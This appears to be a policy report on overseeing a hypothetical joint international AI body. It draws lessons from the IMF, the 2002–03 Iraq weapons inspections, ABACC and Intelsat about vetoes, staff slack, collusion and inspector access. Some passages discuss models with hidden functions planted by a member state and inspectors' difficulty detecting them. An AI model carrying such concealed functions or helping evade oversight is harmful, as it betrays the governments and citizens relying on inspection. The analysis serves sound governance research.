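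Staff can exploit disagreement among the principals, which can make slack worse. *Master or Servant* (Copelovitch 2008) developed this argument for the International Monetary Fund, whose five largest shareholders at the time were the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. Member governments sit on the Fund's Executive Board, but the staff negotiate and design the loans. The Board can't approve a loan until the staff propose one, and it almost never changes a proposal. If the staff expect a decision they won't like, they can withhold the proposal. The director of a joint AI body would have similar power if he decided which training runs and test results reached the board.

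Copelovitch argues that disagreement among the five governments can have three effects. First, they may fight over a loan, and the reluctant governments might demand a smaller one or more conditions. In 1995, for example, the United States wanted to rescue Mexico, but European governments had weaker ties to it and worried about encouraging reckless borrowing. Second, the governments may trade favours, each supporting a loan that another badly wants in the hope of similar treatment later. Board minutes on Mexico and Korea indicate that this happened in the 1980s and 1990s. Third, disagreement may leave the staff freer to do what they want.

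Which of these happens depends on how much the governments care. Copelovitch expects governments to fight or trade favours when they have a strong collective interest in a country borrowing from the IMF, and the staff to have more freedom when governments have little interest. He found strong support for this in IMF lending from 1984 to 2003. In a joint AI body, governments would care intensely about who could copy the model weights, and would probably watch closely how the staff handled them. They might care much less about how long the staff kept private citizens' conversations with a model, and so notice less of what the staff did with those conversations.

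Staff freedom can sometimes benefit the public. Public-choice writers such as Roland Vaubel expect international officials to seek larger budgets and more influence, but Copelovitch allows that freer staff might instead act as neutral experts. Close control can also do harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. If an AI body's staff had no independence, none of them could refuse the order to the six engineers.

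It also matters whether governments direct the body jointly or separately. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) draw this distinction in their economic analysis of common agency. Shareholders may disagree about a company's aims, but economists can treat them as a single principal if they set its managers' pay collectively. The members of an AI body would be in the same position if one board set the director's budget, pay and instructions, but not if A lent the computers, B supplied the chips and C paid for the engineers, each on its own terms. In that case, the director could tell each government that the others' conditions prevented him from meeting its conditions.

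Theorists disagree about whether international staff are harder to control than national ones. Ginsburg expects more slack internationally, partly because the chain from citizens to officials has at least one extra link. Citizens choose politicians, who delegate to a group of states, which delegates to international officials. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one. Both views can be right if good monitoring can make up for the extra link.

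### A veto that protects the abuse

Members can use a veto to block the repair of an abuse as well as the abuse itself. Suppose that A's leader will vote to release the model with the hidden function and will vote against any repair. Each of the other four members has a 0.3 chance of missing the function and voting for the release. Once someone has found it, each of the four has a 0.9 chance of voting for the repair. Assuming the four decide independently, the chances of release and repair depend on how many of the five votes the rules require.

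| Votes required | Chance that the release passes | Chance that the repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Four of five | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Five of five | 0.01 | 0 |

The body could require all five votes for a release and only three for a repair. The IMF's voting rules already differ by type of decision. When Copelovitch was writing, many decisions needed 70 to 85% of the votes, and the United States, with 17.1%, could block an increase in members' financial quotas or an amendment to the Fund's founding articles. It had no formal veto over loans, which needed only a simple majority.

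With AI, however, a repair usually means releasing a new version of the model, and A could reasonably object that the new version might have a hidden function too. A better rule would let three members withdraw a model but require all five to approve its replacement. If the members then deadlocked, the ministries would have no model, which is safer than having one that copies their papers. The board could get a similar result by approving each model for six months at a time, so that a model went out of use unless the board renewed its approval. Both rules would cause problems once hospitals or air defences relied on the model. A member could threaten to cut everyone off unless it got its way on something unrelated.

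Deadlock also encourages members to go elsewhere. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone, 2011) describes how world trade talks stalled after the World Trade Organization was created in 1995. Developing countries led by Brazil, India and China wanted reform of agricultural trade before they would agree to anything else, while industrialised countries blocked progress on agriculture. Countries with good alternatives turned to deals with one or a few partners. In AI, the countries with the best alternatives would be those able to build frontier models themselves. If deadlock in a joint body drove them back to national projects, the remaining members would lose access to the most powerful systems and the ability to inspect them.

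### When the strongest member cares most

A dominant member may be able to control an international organisation without a veto or even a majority. Stone distinguishes three sources of influence in such organisations. Structural power comes from attractive alternatives outside the organisation, particularly if using them would hurt other members. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the organisation's head or influencing what reaches the agenda. *Controlling Institutions* concludes that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules are generally designed to protect weak ones.

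Stone argues that weak states let a powerful state control policy temporarily when its interests are strongly affected, because they want it to take part. In return, they get a larger formal share of control in ordinary times than their strength would justify. Governments rarely make this bargain explicit. At the IMF, Stone argues, a weak Executive Board and a strong management give the United States a back channel for controlling the organisation.

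If a joint AI body worked like this, several years of fair votes would be weak evidence of how A would behave in a crisis. A would care most about a model that seemed likely to give it a decisive military or economic lead, and the other members would then also have the strongest reasons to restrain A. The prediction from the silence game therefore needs a qualification. Rivals may try to restrain an abuse that changes their relative power and still fail, because the member that gains from it is strong enough to bypass them.

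Suppose the strongest member, A, loses 5 in bad publicity and lost trust each time it interferes in the body's work. A follows the rules when it would gain only 2 by interfering, and breaks them when it would gain 20. The other members could raise the loss to 25, but A would then leave if it could gain 15 by building the model alone. To restrain A, they have to make it lose more than it gains from either interfering or leaving, and A might refuse to join on those terms.

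Stone thinks bad publicity usually keeps powerful states from interfering all the time, but interference in a secret AI body would attract little publicity.

Other scholars, including Kleine, put less weight on power. In the journal issue that Stone's 2013 article introduces, Kleine studies law-making in the European Union. She argues that informal practices arose there because governments needed to make allowances for one another's political difficulties at home while discouraging unjustified requests for special treatment. If she is right, bending the rules can sometimes help every member. Her case may differ from Stone's main one because the European Union has several strong members. Stone says that where no single member dominates, a handful of major ones share and negotiate informal control.

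The choice of members would therefore affect which failure was more likely. A joint body of the United States and its allies would probably have one dominant member and so be more exposed to informal control. A body that included both the United States and China would be harder for either to control alone, but more prone to deadlock.

### Possible safeguards

More members would make collusion harder if they had to divide the gains. A total gain of 20 a year gives five governments 4 each. Ten governments would get only 2 each, and *d* would have to reach 0.89 for silence to hold. With twenty, each would gain 1 and silence would never hold. Secrets are also harder to keep in a larger group. If each government keeps quiet with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all do is 0.59 for five governments and 0.35 for ten. But some gains don't shrink when more governments share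 them. Every government can use a copy of the same surveillance tool, so adding members might do little to prevent that kind of abuse. Adding members would probably also give the staff more disagreements to exploit and make unanimous votes harder to win where they are required. It would do little to limit a dominant member's control if the newcomers depended on that member. Stone describes how poor countries appeal to the United States to use its informal influence on their behalf, and make political concessions in return.

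Including countries with different political systems could reduce the number of abuses that suit every member government. An elected government might fear voters' reaction if they learned that the body was helping to track journalists, while a government without competitive elections would have less to fear. But governments with different aims can still agree not to expose each other's abuses. Suppose one abuse benefits government A by 9 units a year and harms government B by 1, and another benefits B by 9 and harms A by 1. B would expose A's abuse if it were the only one, but with both in place each government gains 8. This bargain wouldn't work for abuses that only shifted power between A and B, because one government's gain would be the other's loss. Mixed membership therefore does least to prevent the bargains that are most dangerous for citizens and outsiders. It also makes deadlock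 more likely and gives the staff more freedom. Hawkins and colleagues expect states with more divergent preferences to be less willing to delegate to an international organisation, so such a body might never be created.

A member's right to publish evidence without the board's permission would increase what a government gains by exposing abuse. In the silence game, a government that can't prove its case in public gains little from exposure and may always prefer silence. It would also give a dominant member more to lose by interfering, and would bypass a veto on releasing information, though not a veto on repairs. The right is useless if every government gains from the abuse, because none would want to use it. It also carries a serious security risk, since evidence of a hidden function might show others how to build one. Publishing only to cleared experts from all the member countries would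 be safer but would put less public pressure on the wrongdoer.

Giving each member the right to halt work would deal more directly with a veto on repairs. B could stop the copying at once, even if A and A's friends opposed it. But this right would make deadlock over ordinary work much worse, and B could threaten a halt to win trade concessions or to slow A's best model. The board could limit both problems by letting a halt lapse after thirty days unless three members voted to extend it. Someone would also have to enforce the halt, which would be difficult if the computers were in A.

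Rotating inspectors between posts would make it harder for them to strike lasting bargains with the staff. An inspector who will be gone in six months has little to gain from favours promised for next year, which means a low *d* in the silence game. Rotation would also keep A from assigning the same friendly inspector to its most sensitive work. It would have no effect on a veto and little on collusion between governments, which could continue however often the inspectors changed. The main drawback is lost knowledge. Copelovitch cites the political scientist Lisa Martin's argument that IMF staff know more than the Fund's executive directors, partly because directors change more often, and that this makes the Board more inclined to accept the staff's proposals. An AI inspector who had just learned how a model was trained might have to leave before she could recognise what was wrong with it.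 Overlapping terms would help, because departing inspectors could train their successors.

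## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: the same question put to both systems

In late 2002 two groups tried to find out whether Iraq still had the weapons programmes that the UN Security Council had banned after the Gulf War. American intelligence agencies worked in secret and answered to the president and to cleared legislators. UN inspectors worked inside Iraq and answered to a Council whose members disagreed bitterly about going to war. Few cases allow such a direct comparison between classified oversight and oversight by rival governments. The case differs from a joint AI body in an important way, because the inspectors were examining a weak country that had no say over them, while the government pressing hardest for war was the Council's strongest member.

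### An estimate that few senators read

American agencies set out their collective view in a National Intelligence Estimate, a classified paper in which each agency can record its dissent. Bob Graham then chaired the Senate's intelligence committee. In a 2007 article for the St. Petersburg Times, *Rushing Past Warning Signs*, he recalled that no estimate of Iraq's weapons existed when the White House began pressing for war. His committee had to order one, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, resisted.

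The agencies then wrote it in less than three weeks and sought no outside review. One official later said that outsiders could only have supplied an "amen chorus", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and said it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. But the State and Energy Departments doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium.

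Every senator could read the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq before the Senate voted to authorise war on 11 October 2002. Asked later by The Hill for *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had read all of it. The Washington Post had earlier put the number at six, a former committee staff member was sure it was below ten, and the committee said it had no record. Many senators relied on summaries and on briefings from the officials who were making the case for war. Reading the full text might not have changed the result. Of those who read it, Patrick Leahy voted against the war, but Pat Roberts concluded that Iraq had the weapons.

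Citizens had only a public version, which Graham says omitted the dissents. The Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* described how firm assertions replaced hedged judgments. For example, the classified passage on chemical stocks began with an admission that the agencies had "little specific information", which the public version left out.

### What committee members could say

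Some of the cleared legislators noticed the gap between the secret evidence and the public case. Richard Durbin, a member of the committee, said years later that he had known the public was being misled but kept quiet because members were "sworn to secrecy", as The Washington Times (2007) reported.

Senator Carl Levin went further and challenged Tenet in public. The CIA had listed 105 sites in Iraq as high or medium priorities for a weapons search. At two hearings in February 2003, Tenet said that the agency had briefed the inspectors on all of them. Levin told him that classified figures contradicted this, but he couldn't disclose them. The CIA declassified the figures in January 2004, ten months after the invasion, and they showed that it had shared information on only 84 of the sites. In *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, Levin (2004) accused Tenet of hiding the shortfall because revealing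 it would have strengthened the case for letting inspections continue. The CIA replied that it had chosen the intelligence most likely to help the inspectors, who already knew many of the sites.

Legislators who spoke out also took a political risk. Durbin (2003), in *Misleading the American People*, told the Senate that White House officials wanted him off the committee for revealing, among other things, that the government had identified 550 suspect sites. He said the government had declassified the number a month before he used it. A CIA letter that Levin later published supports him by listing the number among those already released.

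### The inspectors' findings

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002, giving Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The resolution gave inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice and to interview scientists in private. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme.

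Between 27 November 2002 and mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Blix told the Council on 7 March that his teams could carry out no-notice inspections all over the country, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry records. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists but got only 14.

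The inspectors did find violations. They discovered 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty warheads that could have carried chemical weapons, and they supervised the destruction of 72 banned missiles. These finds matter because inspectors who overlooked everything would also have reported no stockpiles and looked just as accurate afterwards.

In January, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In June, after the invasion, he reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continuing weapons programmes, but he did not say that Iraq was disarmed. *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003) quotes him as saying that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed. He said that they might exist, and that it was for Iraq to account for them. This position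 was easier to defend than the American estimate, in which analysts had to commit to a judgment.

ElBaradei was more definite. In his IAEA report to the Council on 7 March 2003, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said that three months of inspections had found no "plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had handed over design documents, purchase records and committee minutes about the tubes. The IAEA used these, along with interviews and a team of centrifuge experts, to work out why the specifications had changed over the years. It concluded that Iraq probably wanted the tubes for rockets, as Iraq claimed, and that it was very unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned them for centrifuges.

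### The forged Niger papers

In the same speech, ElBaradei said that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. Both systems had examined the documents, so the case offers an unusually precise test.

The United States got the documents first. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. A State Department analyst was suspicious of them as soon as they reached his office. An accompanying document, with the same odd stamp, described a military campaign against the major powers in which Iraq and Iran were on the same side. In January 2003 he told colleagues in other agencies that the sale agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA had filed its first copy in a vault, and its analysts did not ask for another until that January.

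On 28 January President Bush nevertheless told the country that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. Senators on the intelligence committee had reason to doubt the claim, because the CIA's deputy director had told them in October that the British had overstated it. On 29 January Levin wrote to the CIA to ask what the agencies knew.

The IAEA asked for the evidence on 6 January and received the documents on 4 February. According to a reporter's account in BusinessLIVE (2023), Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, confirmed within hours that they were forged, using a few internet searches. The IAEA also questioned both governments, compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger and consulted outside experts. It gave the United States its conclusion on 3 March, and ElBaradei made it public four days later.

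| | State Department analyst | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Received the papers | Mid-October 2002 | 4 February 2003 |
| First doubts or finding | At once | By 3 March 2003 |
| Told colleagues or the US government | October 2002 and January 2003 | 3 March 2003 |
| Told the public | Never | 7 March 2003 |

The analyst was right months before the IAEA, though he had no access to Iraq and no rival government behind him. The national system failed because his doubts did not reach the people who needed them. When the American government gave the papers to the IAEA, it warned that it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. The CIA left that warning out of its 27 February reply to Levin, so on this point an international agency received a franker answer than a senator with a clearance.

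Publication also drew a quick response. On 11 March the CIA told the secretary of defense, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion. But the public could not read this secret paper until 2019.

### What later searches and inquiries found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission, later compared the group's findings with the prewar intelligence and judged that the agencies had been wrong about almost everything except missiles.

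| Subject | US estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme; the State Department dissented | No evidence of a revival | No evidence of an attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, probably at least 100 tonnes of agents | A few old or empty munitions; some stocks unaccounted for | No substantial stocks or credible signs of renewed production |
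| Biological | The programme was active and larger than before the Gulf War | No mobile laboratories found; old stocks unresolved | No stocks and no mobile laboratories |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN range limit | Same finding; destruction under way | Same finding |

Both systems were right about missiles, and the inspectors came closer to the truth on every other point. Of those other points, only their nuclear finding was a firm answer that proved correct, because they had declined to reach a conclusion on chemical and biological weapons.

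The Senate committee found in its 2004 report that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The committee blamed poor analysis and "group think", and found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors about weapons. Its staff worked mainly from reports that the agencies had held before the war, so the committee could in principle have discovered the weaknesses in October 2002. But the work took a year, more than 200 interviews and over 30,000 pages of documents, and the White House still refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefs.

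The committee left political leaders' public statements to a later inquiry, which it finished in June 2008, more than five years after the invasion. Members approved the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) by 10 votes to 5. Jay Rockefeller, by then the chairman, presented it in the Congressional Record (2008). He said that intelligence had supported many of the administration's statements, though the intelligence itself was flawed, and that other statements, especially on a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida, had no such support. He also complained that the administration could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who released the rest risked prosecution. Most Republicans on the committee rejected the report, so its findings on the president's conduct carried less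 weight than the 2004 findings on the agencies.

Voters could not see the evidence, but they had some influence on this work because elections could change who led the committee. Its Republican chairman ended an investigation of a Pentagon office in 2004, and the committee reopened it in 2007, after the Democrats won control of the Senate.

Britain followed a similar course. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research organisation, noted that Lord Butler's 2004 review blamed analysts and the system instead of political leaders. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported only in 2016, was much harder on ministers. It concluded that they had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

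### Why the findings did not stop the war

The inspectors passed two of the four tests set out earlier. They noticed what was missing and reported it publicly within days. They found it much harder to persuade the governments that were planning to invade.

When UNMOVIC inspected a vaccine institute that the estimate had linked to biological weapons, it found no sign of weapons work. American analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. The CIA similarly suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA about the tubes. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so the suspicion of deception had some basis, but it left almost no way for an inspection to change the analysts' minds.

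Suppose an analyst begins with a 0.9 probability that Iraq has hidden stocks. If inspectors would find such stocks 95% of the time, a search that finds nothing should reduce the probability to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or about 0.31. If they would find them only half the time, the probability falls to 0.82, and if Iraq can always fool them, it stays at 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument was largely about how good the inspectors were. A joint AI body would face the same argument whenever its experts examined a model and found no hidden function.

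Most members of the Security Council were not convinced that war was necessary, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a further resolution to authorise it. The Council could withhold its approval but could not stop American troops. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) records that UNMOVIC made its last inspections on 17 March, that its staff left the next day, and that the invasion began on 19 March.

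Acting without approval did have drawbacks. According to a newspaper column that Durbin had printed in the Senate record that July, non-Americans made up only 7% of the coalition's soldiers, and the lack of UN approval had deprived the United States of useful allies. The Bush administration had evidently been willing to accept this, as Stone's theory of international organisations would predict when a powerful state cares intensely about the outcome.

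The national system did no better at this stage. Congress could have refused to authorise or fund the war, a power the Council lacked. But Congress authorised the war before the inspectors arrived and did not reconsider after they reported.

### Rivalry, method and access

A comparison with other investigators suggests that the inspectors' accuracy owed more to their access to Iraq than to the rivalry among the governments they served.

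France opposed the invasion and had good reason to test American claims. Yet in November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the United States learned that the French had relied on the same forged papers. Governments on opposite sides of the dispute had made the same mistake, as the five members in the earlier example might if they all read the same logs.

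No rival governments supervised the Iraq Survey Group, but it could search almost anywhere, and its conclusions embarrassed the government that had sent it. By then, however, the war was over and the absence of weapons was hard to deny. An American team with the same access in February 2003 might have faced much more pressure.

Loss of access also helps explain the American estimate. The Senate committee found that the agencies had relied heavily on UN information until inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and afterwards on satellite images, fragmentary reports and informants outside the country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) disputes part of this. It points out that American public assessments stayed fairly reasonable until 2002 and then changed suddenly, although the inspectors had been gone for nearly four years. It argues that the shift suggests, but doesn't prove,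 undue influence from policymakers. Both explanations could be right. Without inspectors, the agencies had little evidence to correct them, which would have made it easier for assumptions or political pressure to shape their estimates.

Rivalry better explains why the inspectors could publish what they found. ElBaradei delivered his findings to fifteen governments in an open meeting, and no single government could classify them. France or Russia could have objected if he had softened them to please Washington, and the United States would have objected if he had ignored Iraqi violations. In the national system, the administration whose claims were in doubt also decided which evidence the public could see. The inspectors were also independent because they had professional reputations to protect and a method that others could check, particularly in the case of the Niger papers.

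The inspectors' access was exceptional. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and faced an invasion force on its borders. ElBaradei thought that growing international pressure might explain why Iraq had recently become more cooperative. A dominant member of a joint AI body would face no comparable pressure to open its computers to inspection, and nobody in 2003 proposed sending Blix to inspect American weapons laboratories. The case is therefore good evidence that an international team can reach an accurate finding against the wishes of its strongest member, but almost no evidence that such a team could investigate that member.

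One success is also weak evidence of how often inspectors are right. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. Inspectors had much weaker powers then, which again suggests that their accuracy depends on access.

### When a member used the inspectors to spy

The strongest evidence against relying on rival governments comes from UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which began work in 1991. It destroyed large quantities of Iraqi weapons, but it depended on governments to lend it experts, equipment and intelligence. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that for three years American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in its teams and used them to listen to Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge.

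Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. They left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Iraq had also obstructed inspections for years and wanted sanctions lifted, so the espionage was only one reason. But it meant that Iraq's convenient accusation was now true, which made it much harder for governments friendly to Iraq to defend the commission.

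Russia, China and France already often opposed the United States and Britain on the Council in those years, but their disagreement did not prevent the spying or expose it quickly. The member with the best technology had supplied tools that neither the other members nor UNSCOM could fully examine.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The new inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue through the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme instead of by their own governments. This reform weakens the earlier case for engineers on loan. The director of a joint AI body would find it harder to intimidate an engineer whom country B pays and promotes, but B could more easily use her as a spy. Putting her on the body's payroll reduces the risk of spying but gives the director more power over her. UNMOVIC dealt with this problem by having its chairman report to the Council every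 quarter, with a separate college of commissioners to advise him.

The spying also hurt the United States, whose agencies had to judge Iraq's weapons after 1998 without the inspectors they had relied on. An interviewer who questioned Baute for PNNL, an American government laboratory, said that when the IAEA exposed the Niger forgery, states again became wary of letting inspectors use intelligence. The interviewer thought this was unfortunate, because the IAEA had shown that it would check governments' intelligence before believing it.

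## International bodies run by rivals or unequal partners

The UN's last round of inspections in Iraq lasted less than four months and covered a country that had no say in how they were run. Four longer-lived bodies come closer to what a joint AI body would have to do. In one, two former rivals inspect each other's nuclear plants. In another, one member began with most of the votes and nearly all the technology. In the third, fifteen governments, some of them bitterly opposed, supervised tens of billions of dollars in trade. The fourth judges Iran's nuclear programme while its strongest member is at war with Iran. The important facts in each case are who watched, what they cared about, what they could see and stop, and how the public found out.

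### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule, and neither accepted full international inspection. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, to check that neither diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of the inspectors have other jobs in the nuclear industry and join ABACC only for particular missions, which makes them more effective, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

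ABACC's inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, measure the material with portable instruments and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to confirm that plants matched their declared designs. It reports 119 inspections in 2025.

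Brazil and Argentina share control equally. Each names two of the four members of the governing commission and six of the twelve members of the secretariat, and the two top posts alternate every year. The amount of inspection in each country depends on the nuclear material to be checked. In 2024, inspections took 387 inspector-days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, although Argentina has twice as many facilities. The difference was largely because Brazil was moving spent fuel at one of its power stations.

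An Argentine inspector who comes from the nuclear industry knows what a Brazilian plant might try to hide, but she also knows that Brazilians will soon inspect Argentina's plants, so each side has a reason to go easy on the other. The IAEA reduces this risk because it has no plants of its own to protect. Under an agreement in force since 1994, it inspects the same plants, often jointly with ABACC.

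ABACC can't shut down a plant. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other can suspend or end it and notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Neither has done so, and ABACC concluded in its 2024 report that both countries had kept their commitments. ABACC's clean record is harder to interpret than the record of the inspectors in Iraq, who found illegal missiles. The best evidence that ABACC works is that a second agency checks the same plants.

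### The screens at Resende

Brazil has also limited what inspectors can see. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying their design was a trade secret. The IAEA wanted a full view. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed covered.

Inspectors can learn a good deal without seeing a centrifuge, because uranium that goes in has to come out. If *F* kilograms go in, *P* come out as product and *W* as waste, then *F* = *P* + *W*. The same must hold for the fissile isotope, uranium-235, so *Fx* = *Py* + *Wz*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are its shares in the three streams. Together these give

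*P* = *F*(*x* − *z*)/(*y* − *z*)

A plant that takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produces fuel at 4% and waste at 0.3% should make about 111 kg of fuel. If it declares only 95 kg, inspectors know to ask about the other 16 kg. This calculation wouldn't catch an operator who secretly fed in extra uranium and drew off the product through a hidden pipe, so checking the pipes mattered more than checking the centrifuges.

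A compromise like this would be much harder to reach for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the accountability of the IAEA's inspection system as strong because inspectors can count and measure physical things. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. Nobody has an equation that the engineer from country B could use to calculate how much of the model's behaviour was left out of the declaration, so she would have to see much more of the model than an ABACC inspector sees of a centrifuge.

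### Which came first, trust or inspection?

Relations between Argentina and Brazil had improved long before 1991. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both had military governments. Argentina told Brazil about its secret enrichment plant shortly before announcing it in 1983. Both countries then returned to civilian rule, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. Formal inspection began only after all this, so it can't have created the original trust.

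ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Argentina and Brazil, may have helped extend the trust between them to outsiders. Marzo (2025), ABACC's Secretary, reports that after founding the agency, the two countries brought the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America into force at home, then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both had long rejected as discriminatory. A government that had already opened its plants to its neighbour gave up less by opening them to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But two civilian governments that wanted foreign technology and better relations with Washington might have joined these treaties anyway.

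ABACC's inspections continued at their usual rate in 2024 and 2025, even though Presidents Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva were on openly bad terms. Routine inspections may therefore outlast the friendship that made them possible, although neither president suggested that the other was building a bomb.

### Intelsat and the American majority

Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, had a dominant member, unlike ABACC. Before Intelsat began in 1964, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology wasn't good enough, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

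The interim agreement gave the United States 61.0% of the votes (annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). The governing committee tried to act unanimously, but if it couldn't, a majority of votes cast was enough to decide ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. New members could never hold more than 17% of the votes between them, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their original shares and the United States would keep a majority of at least 50.6%.

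Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and large contracts, required the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5 points, so the United States could block any of them. To pass one, it needed some support from Europe, which had 30.5 points, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. A united Europe could therefore block these decisions too, but on several of the most urgent matters, such as launches, it could do so for only sixty days. The requirement then fell to 8.5 points, exactly what the three non-European partners could supply.

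The American member was Comsat, a private company created under a 1962 law. It cast the American votes and also managed the system for the other members, so the dominant member was also the staff. The partners had some ways to watch it. Comsat had to give their representatives the information they needed to do their jobs and let them inspect its accounts of shared costs. It also needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000. Members could nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, but the committee's choices needed Comsat's agreement. In the example of the six engineers, this would be like giving the director a veto over which engineer country B sent.

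The partners cared most about money and technology. They complained that Comsat kept too much research for itself, and under their pressure the share it contracted out rose from 13% in 1968 to 50% in 1972. But European firms lacked the skill to win contracts against American companies, which were so far ahead that Intelsat was still spending 92% of its money in the United States, though the country had supplied only 52% of its capital.

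### How the partners reduced American control

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. The talks ended in 1971 with a new agreement, which took effect in 1973 and appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

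| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, and never below about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Could the United States decide alone? | Yes, on ordinary matters | No |
| Could it block a decision alone? | Yes | No, if all but two of the other governors agreed |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, under a contract that then ended |
| Separate satellite systems | Members committed themselves to a single global system | Members had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations |

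Blocking power changed because a substantive decision could now pass in two ways. It needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three allies to stop a proposal from passing the second way. The new agreement also created an assembly in which every member state had one vote, though most of its powers were to advise, review and confirm.

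This is evidence that partners can limit a dominant member, because the United States could have refused a new agreement and kept its majority. The old agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, and the new one needed approval from states holding two-thirds of the old quotas.

The United States probably agreed because it needed the other members. It wanted a satellite system that would win over developing countries during the Cold War, and an American monopoly would have undermined that aim. Satellite calls to France also required the French to allow a ground station. To get a quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States had also promised in 1964 to renegotiate later.

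The United States also gave up fairly little when it conceded its majority in Intelsat. Armed forces built their own satellites, so the partners never got a say over the uses that mattered most to national security. Fair voting rules in a joint AI body would do just as little to restrain a dominant member that kept its military models outside it. Change was also slow, with the American majority lasting until a second treaty took effect in 1973, nine years after the first agreement, and Comsat remaining the manager until 1979. An AI project might settle the balance of power long before its members agreed on a second treaty.

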